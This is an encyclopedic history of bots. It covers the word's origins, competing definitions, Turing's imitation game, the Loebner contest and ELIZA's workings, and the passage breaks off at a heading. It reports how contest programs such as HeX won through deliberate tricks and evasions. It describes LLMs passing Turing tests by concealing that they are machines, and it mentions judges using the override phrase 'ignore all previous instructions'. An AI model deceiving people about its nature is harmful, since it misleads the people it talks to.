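# The history of bots, from Turing's imitation game to conversational assistants

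## What "bot" means and where the word came from

A bot is a computer program that automatically does something a person would otherwise do, usually over a network. The word is short for "robot". Bots that hold conversations are called chatbots. One may answer questions about a late parcel on a shop's website, and another may draft a letter or explain a tax form. Many other bots never talk to anyone. Crawlers, for instance, fetch web pages by following links from one page to the next, and search engines build their indexes from these pages.

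Programs that fit this description are older than the name. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking typed questions. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, which answered typed remarks in the manner of a psychotherapist. ELIZA chose its answers using a script, a hand-written set of patterns and replies. The assistants of the 2020s instead use large language models, which are neural networks that can converse and write after developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

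Chat-room programs, crawlers, voice assistants on phones and automated accounts on social networks came between ELIZA and those assistants. People have called nearly all of them bots. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, the social scientists Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) traced confusion about what the word covers to the earliest writing on bots, in the 1990s, and found that it persisted when they wrote.

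### Robots, daemons and agents

"Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. English speakers were using the word by 1839 for the serfdom of Eastern Europe, according to the Wordorigins entry *robot / android* (2025). The modern sense dates from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers made in a factory exterminate almost the whole human race. Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef, a painter. In a 1933 newspaper piece, translated in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), he recalled telling Josef that he could call the workers *laboři* but found that a bit literal. Josef told him to call them *roboti*. The English form is just as old, since the title page of the first Czech edition has the subtitle "Rossum's Universal Robots" in English (Internet Archive, 2021).

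Čapek's robots were biological creatures that looked like people. By 1927 English speakers were also using the word for machines that did a job a person might have done, even if they had no human shape. In 1930 "robot" was a name for London's automatic traffic signals.

The word "bot", short for "robot", came out of science fiction. The earliest example in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*'s entry for it is from a Richard C. Meredith story in the January 1969 issue of *Amazing Stories*. In the story, "'bots" put the wounded narrator into cold sleep, and the apostrophe marks the missing syllable. In 1977 Gregory Benford still had one character explain to another that "bot" was slang for robot. Both writers used the word for machines rather than programs.

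People who worked with computers already had a word for programs that ran unattended. Around 1963, Fernando Corbató's group at MIT's Project MAC, which was working out how to let many users share one large computer, began to call such programs daemons. A daemon runs in the background without a user calling it. A printer daemon, for example, checks a directory at intervals, prints any file it finds there and then deletes the file. Corbató, who had trained in physics, explained in a letter included in *The Origin of the word Daemon* (2002) that the name came from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that James Clerk Maxwell described sorting fast molecules from slow ones. A newspaper columnist had asked him whether "daemon" stood for "Disk And Executive MONitor", an explanation he had never heard before. A programmers' glossary quoted in *daemons are not to be exorcised* (Beebe, 2018) treats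 the acronym as a later invention.

Oliver Selfridge had used a similar word a few years earlier. Pandemonium, his design for a pattern-recognising program, published in 1959, consisted of many small units called "demons". Each signalled what it had detected, and a master demon selected among their signals. People have mixed up the two spellings ever since, but Selfridge's demons are parts of a program, whereas Corbató's daemon is a program that runs by itself.

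*The Etymology of "Agent" and "Proxy" in Computer Networking Discourse* (Reagle, 1998) traced the technical use of "agent" to 1959 as well, when artificial intelligence researchers wrote of "agents or demons" as the components of a larger self-organising system. Network engineers took up the word in the 1970s for programs that communicate with other programs. By 1989 they were explaining the related term "proxy" by its legal meaning, someone with the power to act for another. Agents became fashionable in the 1990s, with conferences and a special issue of a leading computing journal in 1994. The term "software agent" usually keeps something of this legal sense and means a program that carries out a delegated task on a user's behalf.

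"Bot" as a word for a program appears in print at about the same time. According to the magazine GOOD, the Oxford English Dictionary's first example is a 1990 post titled "Bot-haters Unite!" on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. The poster evidently expected readers to know the word, so it was probably already in use. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary dates its origin to the 1980s. A program called Knowbot also gathered people's contact details from across the internet into a searchable directory. In *The bot scare*, the programmer and bot-maker Darius Kazemi (2019) dates Knowbot to late 1989. Accounts differ on who built it.

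There is little evidence for Kazemi's further suggestion that "bot" replaced "daemon" as the internet spread. According to the entry for *bot* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, people in the early 1990s first called all these programs "robots" and later shortened the word. In 1993 Foner, describing a program that chatted with players in a text-based online game, still wrote "'bot" with an apostrophe. Programmers also still call background processes daemons.

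### What counts as a bot

In the 2000s security researchers also began using "bot" to mean a computer that malicious software had taken over and an outsider controlled remotely. A network of such machines, called a botnet, can send spam in bulk or flood a website with requests until it stops working. By the time politicians began to demand action on bots after the 2016 American election, the word could refer to a program, a hijacked computer or a social media account.

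Three attempts at a definition show how much the meaning of "bot" varies. The oldest, *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996), defines autonomous agents, as distinct from ordinary software, but later writers, including Gorwa and Guilbeault, cite it as a source for the definition of a bot. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time in pursuit of its own agenda. For software, that agenda consists of goals built in by a designer. The agent's actions must also affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails two of these conditions, because it runs once and then stops, and the payslips it prints do not normally change its next input. A thermostat meets all of them. Franklin and Graesser accepted this, and conceded that the class was probably too large to be useful until someone narrowed it.

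Kazemi defines a bot as a computer that tries to talk to people through technology that people designed for talking to each other. By this definition, a robocall from a political candidate is a bot, and so is a computer that sends letters through the mail. An error message is not, because nobody meant error messages for conversation between people.

Gorwa and Guilbeault decline to settle on one definition and sort the existing uses into six kinds:

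- web robots, meaning crawlers and the scrapers that copy data from websites;
- chatbots;
- spambots, which include both hijacked computers and programs that post advertisements in comment sections;
- social bots, automated accounts on a social network that post or reply as a person would;
- sockpuppets and trolls, false identities that people usually run by hand;
- cyborgs, accounts that mix automation with human control.

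None of these authors discusses all five examples in the following table, so some of the answers are inferred from the authors' wording.

| Example | Franklin and Graesser | Gorwa and Guilbeault | Kazemi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | An agent, if it keeps running and its replies affect what it reads next | A bot, but mostly separate from social bots | A bot, if it uses a channel made for people |
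| Crawler | An agent: the links it follows determine what it reads next | A bot of the "web robot" kind | "Not quite" a bot |
| Spellchecker | Not an agent if it runs on command; possibly one if it corrects as the user types | Outside all six kinds | Not a bot |
| Hijacked computer | The virus that took it over is an agent | A bot in the security sense, but not an automated agent | A bot only when it sends people messages, such as spam |
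| Paid human poster | An agent, but not a software agent | A sockpuppet | A troll, not a bot |

The disagreement matters most for crawlers. Security and hosting companies have reported that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, and scholars sometimes repeat the figure when they write about propaganda on social media. Gorwa and Guilbeault found that those companies were counting mostly crawlers and similar programs, which do not talk to anyone.

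Read strictly, Kazemi's definition also excludes a chatbot that has its own window, because no two people ever used that window to talk to each other. That would rule out many of the programs that most people now think of first when they hear the word "bot". Kazemi was writing in 2018 about automated accounts on social media, and the definition works well for those.

All three sources distinguish paid human posters from software, but the public mostly does not. Journalists wrote of "Russian bots" when they meant employees in an office near St Petersburg. Kazemi found people on Twitter using "bot" for anyone whose opinions they disliked. Critics of David Hogg, a student who became a campaigner after surviving the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, called him a "paid bot". Cyborgs are harder to classify, even when people use the word "bot" carefully. Someone who schedules a week of posts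 in advance has automated part of an account, but Gorwa and Guilbeault found no agreed point at which such an account becomes a bot.

They advise asking how each system works, what it can do, and what people use it for. Systems that work in similar ways can have different uses. Activists in Latin America have used automated accounts to organise against corruption, and a foreign government could run much the same software to mislead voters, so a rule based only on the software would treat both uses alike.

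### Talking like a person and acting for one

The competing definitions of "bot" reflect two different ideas of what a bot does. The American Heritage Dictionary's entry *bot* (2022) lists them as separate senses, one for a program that performs automated tasks on the internet, such as a crawler, and one for a program that imitates human behaviour, as in a chat room. The computing dictionary FOLDOC had earlier combined them in its entry *bot* (1999), which defines a bot as something that either operates as an agent for someone or simulates a human activity.

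Programs that talk and programs that act can go wrong in different ways. A program that talks affects the person reading its words, so much depends on what that person takes it to be. ELIZA could only reply, but it could still mislead. A program that acts changes something outside the conversation, or at least uses up resources, so it matters who gave it permission and who bears the consequences. In the 1990s, badly written crawlers could overwhelm a website's server, without deceiving anyone, by requesting too many pages at once.

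Franklin and Graesser noticed a related ambiguity in the word "agent", which can mean one who acts or "one who acts in place of another with permission". A crawler is an agent in both senses, but its permission comes from the company that runs it, and the owner of the website it visits may have given none. A social bot also acts for whoever set it up, but it talks as though it were somebody else.

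The newest programs combine the two ideas. A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. It can discuss a trip and then book it. Writers have readily extended the word "bot" to these newer programs. In his essay *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, James Gleick calls ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, both a "chatbot" and simply "the bot". Merriam-Webster's entry *Bot* includes an example sentence from *Fortune* in January 2026 about the "bots" on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

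### A family tree drawn afterwards

Histories of the chatbot usually run from Turing through Weizenbaum's ELIZA to today's assistants. Neither Turing, in his 1950 paper, nor Weizenbaum, in his 1966 paper, presented his work as part of that history, and the first known use of "'bot" came later, in 1969. ELIZA's fame also obscured Weizenbaum's purpose. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that he meant to build a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and into how people interpret and misinterpret what they read.

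Later writers traced the ancestry of bots in different ways. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015) wrote in *The Rise of Social Bots* that bots had existed since the early days of computers. They credited Turing with envisioning the chatbot and counted ELIZA as a bot. The journalist Andrew Leonard had drawn a different family tree in a 1997 book, summarised by Dena (2005) in *Bots, Demons & Dolls*. He put Corbató's daemon, the "ur-bot", at the root and ELIZA, as "Bot erectus", further up. Leonard expected many programmers to scoff, but argued that the daemon had influenced generations of MIT graduates, who went on to write bots for games and chat.

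Dena had taught the history of bots without mentioning daemons. She remarked that people often show how they define a bot by the ancestors they choose for it. The two family trees fit this, since someone who thinks of a bot as a thing that talks will begin with Turing, while someone who thinks of it as a tireless helper will begin with Corbató. Some of the links are real, however. The program that Foner described in 1993 had competed in a contest modelled on Turing's game, and its source code was not public for that reason.

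## Turing's imitation game and the contests that ran it

The program in Foner's account had entered a contest that goes back to an article in the October 1950 issue of *Mind*, a British philosophy journal. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" To answer it, he would have needed definitions of "machine" and "think". If he took those from ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the matter, which he thought absurd. He quickly replaced the question with a game.

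### How the game works

The first version of the game has three human players and no machine. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y, and asks them questions to find out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If a question is about hair, he might describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help because the man can say the same. They type their answers, ideally on a teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away.

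A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the game between the man and the woman. He gave no other criterion of success, and this one sets no fixed percentage. If men misled interrogators in four games out of ten, a machine would have to do so about as often.

Turing left some details of the game unclear. The machine replaces a man who is posing as a woman, so a literal reader can conclude that the machine should pose as a woman too. But a few pages later a man plays the other part, and Turing assumes that the machine does best by answering as a man naturally would. Later organisers have mostly paired a machine with a person of either sex and asked the judge which one is the person.

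Turing liked the set-up because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. The machine isn't penalized for its appearance, and the interrogator can still bring up almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and finds a checkmate in 15 seconds. It also takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would expose it.

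Turing also saw that the game might be too hard on machines. A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Likewise, a machine might think in a way very unlike human thought, and so could lose the game even though it was thinking. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that if a machine did play well, nobody need worry about the objection.

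Turing allowed only digital computers to take part in the game. With enough storage, enough speed and the right program, one digital computer can in principle imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. Turing could therefore ask whether a single computer, suitably enlarged and programmed, would do well, without considering every possible design. He had an imaginable computer in mind, since the few working in 1950 were far too small.

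### The forecast and its arithmetic

Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game well. By "well" he meant that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so one who is right 70 per cent of the time does better than chance but is still wrong in three games out of ten. The 70 per cent and the five minutes come from Turing's prediction. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of models that imitate particular people, points out that they are not part of his criterion. Organisers have sometimes used them as a pass mark anyway.

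Turing counted storage in binary digits, so his figure of 10⁹ means a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000 bits, roughly one six-thousandth of that. He based his figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end and guessed that higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of the brain's capacity.

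Turing thought engineers would supply the storage and the hard part would be filling it. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 digits, or about 1.1 billion, which is just enough to fill the storage if they discarded nothing. He remarked that a quicker method seemed desirable.

### Teaching a child machine

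Turing's quicker method was to write a program that imitated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers would not have much to write. Since they would not get it right the first time, they would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought this process should be faster than evolution, because mutations are random, whereas an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

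Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. Turing stressed that this did not assume the machine had feelings. He also saw that teaching by these signals alone would be slow, because the number of signals limits how much a pupil can learn from them. The teacher would also need a language for giving orders. Turing had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

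The proposal also gave Turing his best answer to an objection he took from Ada Lovelace. In the 1840s she had written that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing replied that she was describing the evidence she had and was not obliged to claim more. He then took up a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone. He wrote that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had done his calculations carelessly. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer can know every rule in a program and still not know what it will print. Even the teacher of a learning machine will often know little about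 what is going on inside it.

This refutes the idea that programs are predictable. It is a weaker reply to someone who accepts that programs can surprise us but still credits the programmer or the teacher. Turing answered that objection by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted. The remaining question is whether machines have to meet a standard of originality that people may not meet either.

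### The objection from consciousness

Turing replied to nine objections. One concerned telepathy. He thought the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming and suggested putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". The most enduring objection came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had done so.

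Turing took this as a denial that the game could show anything. He argued that, taken to its extreme, it means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, and that the same would then be true of other people. In practice, people instead follow what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing then imagined an oral examination. The examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the poet's sonnet, and the poet answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine's answers as an easy contrivance if it could sustain this kind of exchange.

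Turing's argument works against a critic whose only reason for believing that other people have minds is what they say. But a critic can also reason that other people have bodies and nervous systems like their own, while a computer does not, and so believe that people feel things without believing the same of a machine that talks well. Turing thought there was some mystery about consciousness, but that nobody had to solve it before deciding how well a machine could play the game.

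### A definition, evidence or a thought experiment

Readers still disagree about what Turing wanted the game for. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the Harvard computer scientist Shieber (1994) presented it as a working definition of intelligence, or at least half of one, since anything that passes is intelligent but something intelligent might not pass. He also described other writers' objections to this use. The philosopher Ned Block argued that a test that depends on fooling people is a poor test of intelligence. Robert French thought the opposite fault was more serious, because the test would be so hard for a machine that it was uninteresting as a sufficient condition.

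James Moor proposed a more modest reading, in which a good performance in the game is inductive evidence that the machine is intelligent. A pass after an hour of hard questions would be stronger evidence than a pass after five minutes of talk about the weather, and later discoveries about the machine could outweigh either.

The game could also be called a thought experiment. Turing raised the idea of trying it straight away, but answered that he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones available. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing, remembered the paper as propaganda meant to persuade people to take machine intelligence seriously. He said Turing read parts of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

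None of these readings fits Turing's own words perfectly. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which would be odd if he were trying to define thinking. He also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment, so he cannot have meant the game purely as a thought experiment. Moor's reading has the fewest difficulties, and under it actual trials can matter, provided their conditions are taken into account.

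### The Loebner contest

On 8 November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston hosted what the organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment in New York, paid for the prize. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, which included Weizenbaum. Its members knew that no program of the time had a chance in open conversation, so they made the game easier by giving each terminal one set topic and requiring the judges to talk naturally, "without trickery or guile".

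Ten judges with no special knowledge of computing, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, talked with six programs and two people. The organisers had planned for four people, but some of the rented computers did not work. They also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven so that reporters could meet their deadlines. Each judge ranked the eight contestants from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were programs and those they thought were people.

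The two people had the highest average rankings. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", ranked highest among the programs and won $1,500. Five of the ten judges took it for a human. Two judges made the same mistake about a program that discussed relationship problems, and one did so about a simulated seven-year-old. By Shieber's count, three judges also took Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought that no human could know so much about the subject.

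The missing human contestants may have added to the judges' errors. The judges knew that at least two contestants were human. Exactly two were, so a judge who mistook one of them for a computer had to label a program as human to reach two.

Shieber, one of the referees, thought Weintraub deserved the prize and that the contest had no clear purpose. When judges expect whimsy from a program, it can hardly give a wrong answer, because they will take nonsense as part of the act. Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting to see if the program repeated it later, which the rules did not allow. PARRY, a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient, had benefited from a similar excuse when psychiatrists could not tell its transcripts from those of real patients.

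Shieber argued that a prize can advance a technology if the goal is clear and only just out of reach. His example was Henry Kremer's 1959 prize for human-powered flight, which a team won in 1977. By contrast, he thought an annual flying prize in Leonardo da Vinci's day would have gone first to someone with springs on his shoes, and then to someone with bigger springs. Weintraub won the Loebner prize again in 1992, using the same strategy as before.

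Loebner replied that he had mainly wanted to develop the test itself, which scholars had discussed for decades without anyone holding one. In a letter that Salon (2003) published, he defended it more cautiously as "one measure of intelligence". He had a point about the value of trying it, since nobody before 1991 had needed to decide what counts as a fair question. Shieber's account repeatedly describes referees struggling to do so. For example, they could not agree whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo was still about Washington. But they were learning how to run contests, and the programs hardly improved.

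Education Week (1993) reported that topics ranged from abortion to custom cars and that referees walked around the room to monitor the discussions. The entrants in these years included Julia, the program that Foner wrote about. Its author, Mauldin (1994), described the experience in *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test*. The entire prize committee eventually resigned. In a 2001 message to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Loebner (2001) recalled that he had then required the grand prize winner to handle sound and pictures as well, which drew strong protest. No program ever won the $100,000 grand prize.

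### Winning by tricks

The 1995 contest dropped the set topics, and the programs did much worse. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, the Australian programmer Hutchens (1997) described preparing for the next contest. He gave himself the month of February 1996 to write a program called HeX, reasoning that if it could beat rivals that had taken years to build, something was wrong with the contest.

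He began by reading transcripts of earlier contests and found that the biggest giveaway was word-for-word repetition, so HeX never used the same reply twice. Longer replies also looked more human than short ones. Judges tried to catch programs out with sums and nonsense words, so he wrote witty answers to both.

HeX tried several methods in turn to answer each sentence. It first looked for keywords that matched a stored reply. If it found none, it checked for a common trick question. Next it used MegaHAL, another of Hutchens's programs, which strung words together according to how often they had followed one another in earlier text. If the result contained too few of the judge's keywords, HeX used one of several hundred templates to turn the judge's sentence into an evasive remark. As a last resort, it might accuse the judge of bad grammar. Judges could watch the replies appear letter by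 letter, so Hutchens also had to make HeX imitate human typing speed, pauses and errors.

None of this let the program understand the conversation, and Hutchens called his entries "glorious hacks". He wrote most of his account before the contest. *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, a University of St Andrews page, names him as the programmer of the 1996 winner.

Thomas Whalen, another regular entrant, had given his program a backstory. It played a barely literate cleaner who worked nights, which explained why he did not read newspapers or watch evening television. The cleaner was also in trouble over a stolen radio. Judges agreed that he had the best-defined personality, but Whalen still lost to Weintraub in 1995. Whalen blamed his refusal to use non sequiturs. When his program had no answer, it said so, and the judges had little patience with such replies.

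In June 2014, the University of Reading organised a trial at the Royal Society in London in which a program called Eugene Goostman played a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine. The character's age could explain gaps in his knowledge, and his nationality could explain mistakes in his English. After five-minute typed conversations, 10 of the 30 judges (33 per cent) took him for a human. The organisers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time, on the grounds that it had fooled more than 30 per cent of the judges.

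That threshold comes from Turing's forecast. Weintraub's program had already met it in 1991, when it fooled half its judges, though under much easier rules. Neither result shows whether a machine can mislead people as often as a person can, which was Turing's question.

### Large language models take the test

Language models soon scored much higher. *Who are you?* summarises an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. Players who were paired with a bot recognised it only 60 per cent of the time.

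Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, then ran a series of more careful trials, with ELIZA for comparison. In the first, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), people judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 49.7 per cent of games with the best-performing prompt, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA and 66 per cent for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled version with five-minute conversations, in which people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent.

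In both trials the interrogator talked to one partner at a time, which is easier for the machine than Turing's game because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with. Jones and Bergen restored the three-party form in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first released in 2025. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was the person. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 paid online workers and analysed 1,023 games.

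Some models received only a short prompt, which explained the test and gave background such as recent news. Others also received a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the program as the human. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose it half the time.

| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
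|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73 per cent of games. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not simply guessing, which would have put it near 50 per cent as well. The researchers added fifteen-minute games to meet the complaint that five minutes is too short. These games produced nearly three times as many messages but still gave the interrogators no advantage over the two language models.

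The persona made a large difference. Without it, students recognised both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa as machines far more often than chance, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA. That is fair, but the human witnesses had no such coaching. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether people would have matched the model if they had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

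Americans typing in English might be unusually easy for a model to imitate. In May 2026 Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried the three-party game in Finnish, which has much less text for a model to train on, and predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail. They let the model write its own role prompt so that their skill at prompting would not affect the result. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the human from the model, but the judges showed no sign of the clear ability that the researchers expected.

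Turing kept voices out of his game, and speech is still harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73 per cent of spoken dialogues correctly.

### Why passing rewards concealment

In the imitation game the person can be honest, but the machine has to create a false belief about what it is, so Jones and Bergen describe the test as a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive. Anything a program does better than people can give it away. Turing's machine had to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and Jones and Bergen delayed their models' messages according to the length of the text. Lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human. In 1991, some judges had mistaken Cynthia Clay for a program because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

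A score therefore depends on what judges expect of people and of machines, and these expectations change. GPT-4.5 beat humans by coming closer to what interrogators thought a human would sound like. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. In the Finnish trial, judges who relied on slang and casual grammar were wrong more often than right. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that statistical models could predict interrogators' choices from differences in the wording of the answers. People can also play with these expectations. At a contest that the International Herald Tribune (2001) covered, a human contestant who was making mistakes answered "I need oil" when a judge asked if the contestant was feeling all right.

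The results are still evidence about the machines. To win more than half of its games in the three-party version, a model has to seem more human than the real person in the same game, on subjects it does not choose. ELIZA's tricks were not enough to do this. But few interrogators tested the abilities that Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, so a pass is much better evidence of social fluency than of general intelligence.

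A machine can pass the test and still be distinguishable from a human. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read pairs of transcripts and had to pick the one in which both speakers were human. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was right about 78 per cent of the time. Among Jones and Bergen's human interrogators, the most accurate were those who typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, tactics that the referees in 1991 would have stopped as trickery.

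## The first typed conversations, ELIZA and PARRY

ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen used for comparison, was about sixty years old by then. Weizenbaum wrote it between 1964 and 1966 on Project MAC's shared computer, which people used from separate typewriters. Users typed a remark in ordinary English and pressed return twice, and the computer typed its reply on the same typewriter. They had to leave out question marks, because the system treated them as an instruction to delete the line.

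In his January 1966 paper *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum explained how the program worked, partly to make people less impressed by it. He wrote that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and readers think they could have written it themselves. He thought few programs needed explaining more than ELIZA did.

Weizenbaum named ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess. Users could likewise keep improving the program's speech by editing its script, which was separate from the program. Early scripts included ones in Welsh and German, but the psychotherapist script, DOCTOR, became the famous one.

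### How ELIZA composed a reply

A script consisted mainly of keywords, each with rules for answering a sentence that contained it. ELIZA read the user's sentence from left to right and looked up every word. It replaced some words immediately, changing "I" to "you", "my" to "your" and "am" to "are", so that the user's words would fit into a reply. It also kept the keywords it found in a list called the keystack, with the highest-ranking one on top.

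When ELIZA reached a comma or full stop and had already found a keyword, it discarded the rest of the input. If it had not found one, it discarded everything up to that point and carried on. It therefore never dealt with more than one phrase or sentence at a time.

Weizenbaum based some of the ranks on guesses about what people meant. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. He ranked "everybody" higher because he thought that people who say it usually have someone specific in mind, so ELIZA could ask who the user was thinking of. The DOCTOR script gives its highest rank, 50, to "computer" and similar words. If a user mentioned computers, ELIZA might ask whether computers worried them.

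The sample conversation in the 1966 paper includes the line "It's true. I am unhappy." "It's true" contains no keyword, so ELIZA discards it at the full stop. In the rest of the line, "I" and "am" are keywords of equal rank, and "I" takes priority because it came first. The substitutions change the text to "you are unhappy".

ELIZA then tries the patterns listed under "I", in order. The first needs "you want" or "you need", so it fails. The second looks for "you are", followed at some point by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". In Weizenbaum's notation a 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and the pattern divides the text into six parts:

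| Part | Pattern | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (nothing) |
| 2 | YOU | you |
| 3 | ARE | are |
| 4 | 0 | (nothing) |
| 5 | SAD, UNHAPPY, DEPRESSED or SICK | unhappy |
| 6 | 0 | (nothing) |

Weizenbaum called this step decomposition. The next step, reassembly, uses a template in which a number marks the part to copy. This pattern has four templates, which ELIZA uses in rotation. When the user mentioned being depressed, ELIZA used the first, "I am sorry to hear you are 5", in reply. Now it takes the second, "Do you think coming here will help you not to be 5", replaces the 5 with "unhappy" and types the result.

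None of this requires any information about what unhappiness is. The pattern also matches "I am not unhappy", because the 0 in the fourth position can match "not", and ELIZA could then reply that it was sorry to hear the user was unhappy. Weizenbaum compared the method to a foreigner who understands only the words "I am" and, wanting to seem interested, repeats the rest of the sentence as a question.

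If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA usually replied with a stock remark such as "Please go on", but it could also return to something the user had said earlier. Whenever "my" was the top keyword in a sentence, ELIZA made an extra reply from that sentence and saved it for later. Early in the sample conversation, the user writes that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", which is not a keyword, and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here.

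The program would have typed the same question after any other word it did not recognise, though the question looks like insight here. A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told readers who had found the conversation smooth that its continuity was an illusion. Apart from that last question, each reply depended only on the line before it.

### Why the script was for a therapist

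Weizenbaum needed a kind of conversation in which one side could appear to know almost nothing about the world. He found it in the psychiatric interview, specifically in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, whose followers often reflect a patient's words back. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the request, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

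This saved Weizenbaum from having to store facts about boats or anything else. It also meant that users would make sense of the program's weak replies themselves. As Weizenbaum described it, a speaker who gets a puzzling answer may assume the other party has some deeper purpose and so think more highly of it. But if the speaker has to make too many excuses for the other party, or the excuses start to contradict each other, the speaker decides that it is not so clever after all.

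DOCTOR's role as a therapist let it keep the conversation going by hiding its failures to understand. Weizenbaum thought a useful program would have to reveal those failures so that people could supply what was missing. By 1967 he had replaced the original ELIZA with a new one that could calculate. When a user gave it the radius of a ball and asked for the area, it first asked whether to treat the ball as a circle, and when the user said no, it suggested a sphere.

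### A platform for studying people

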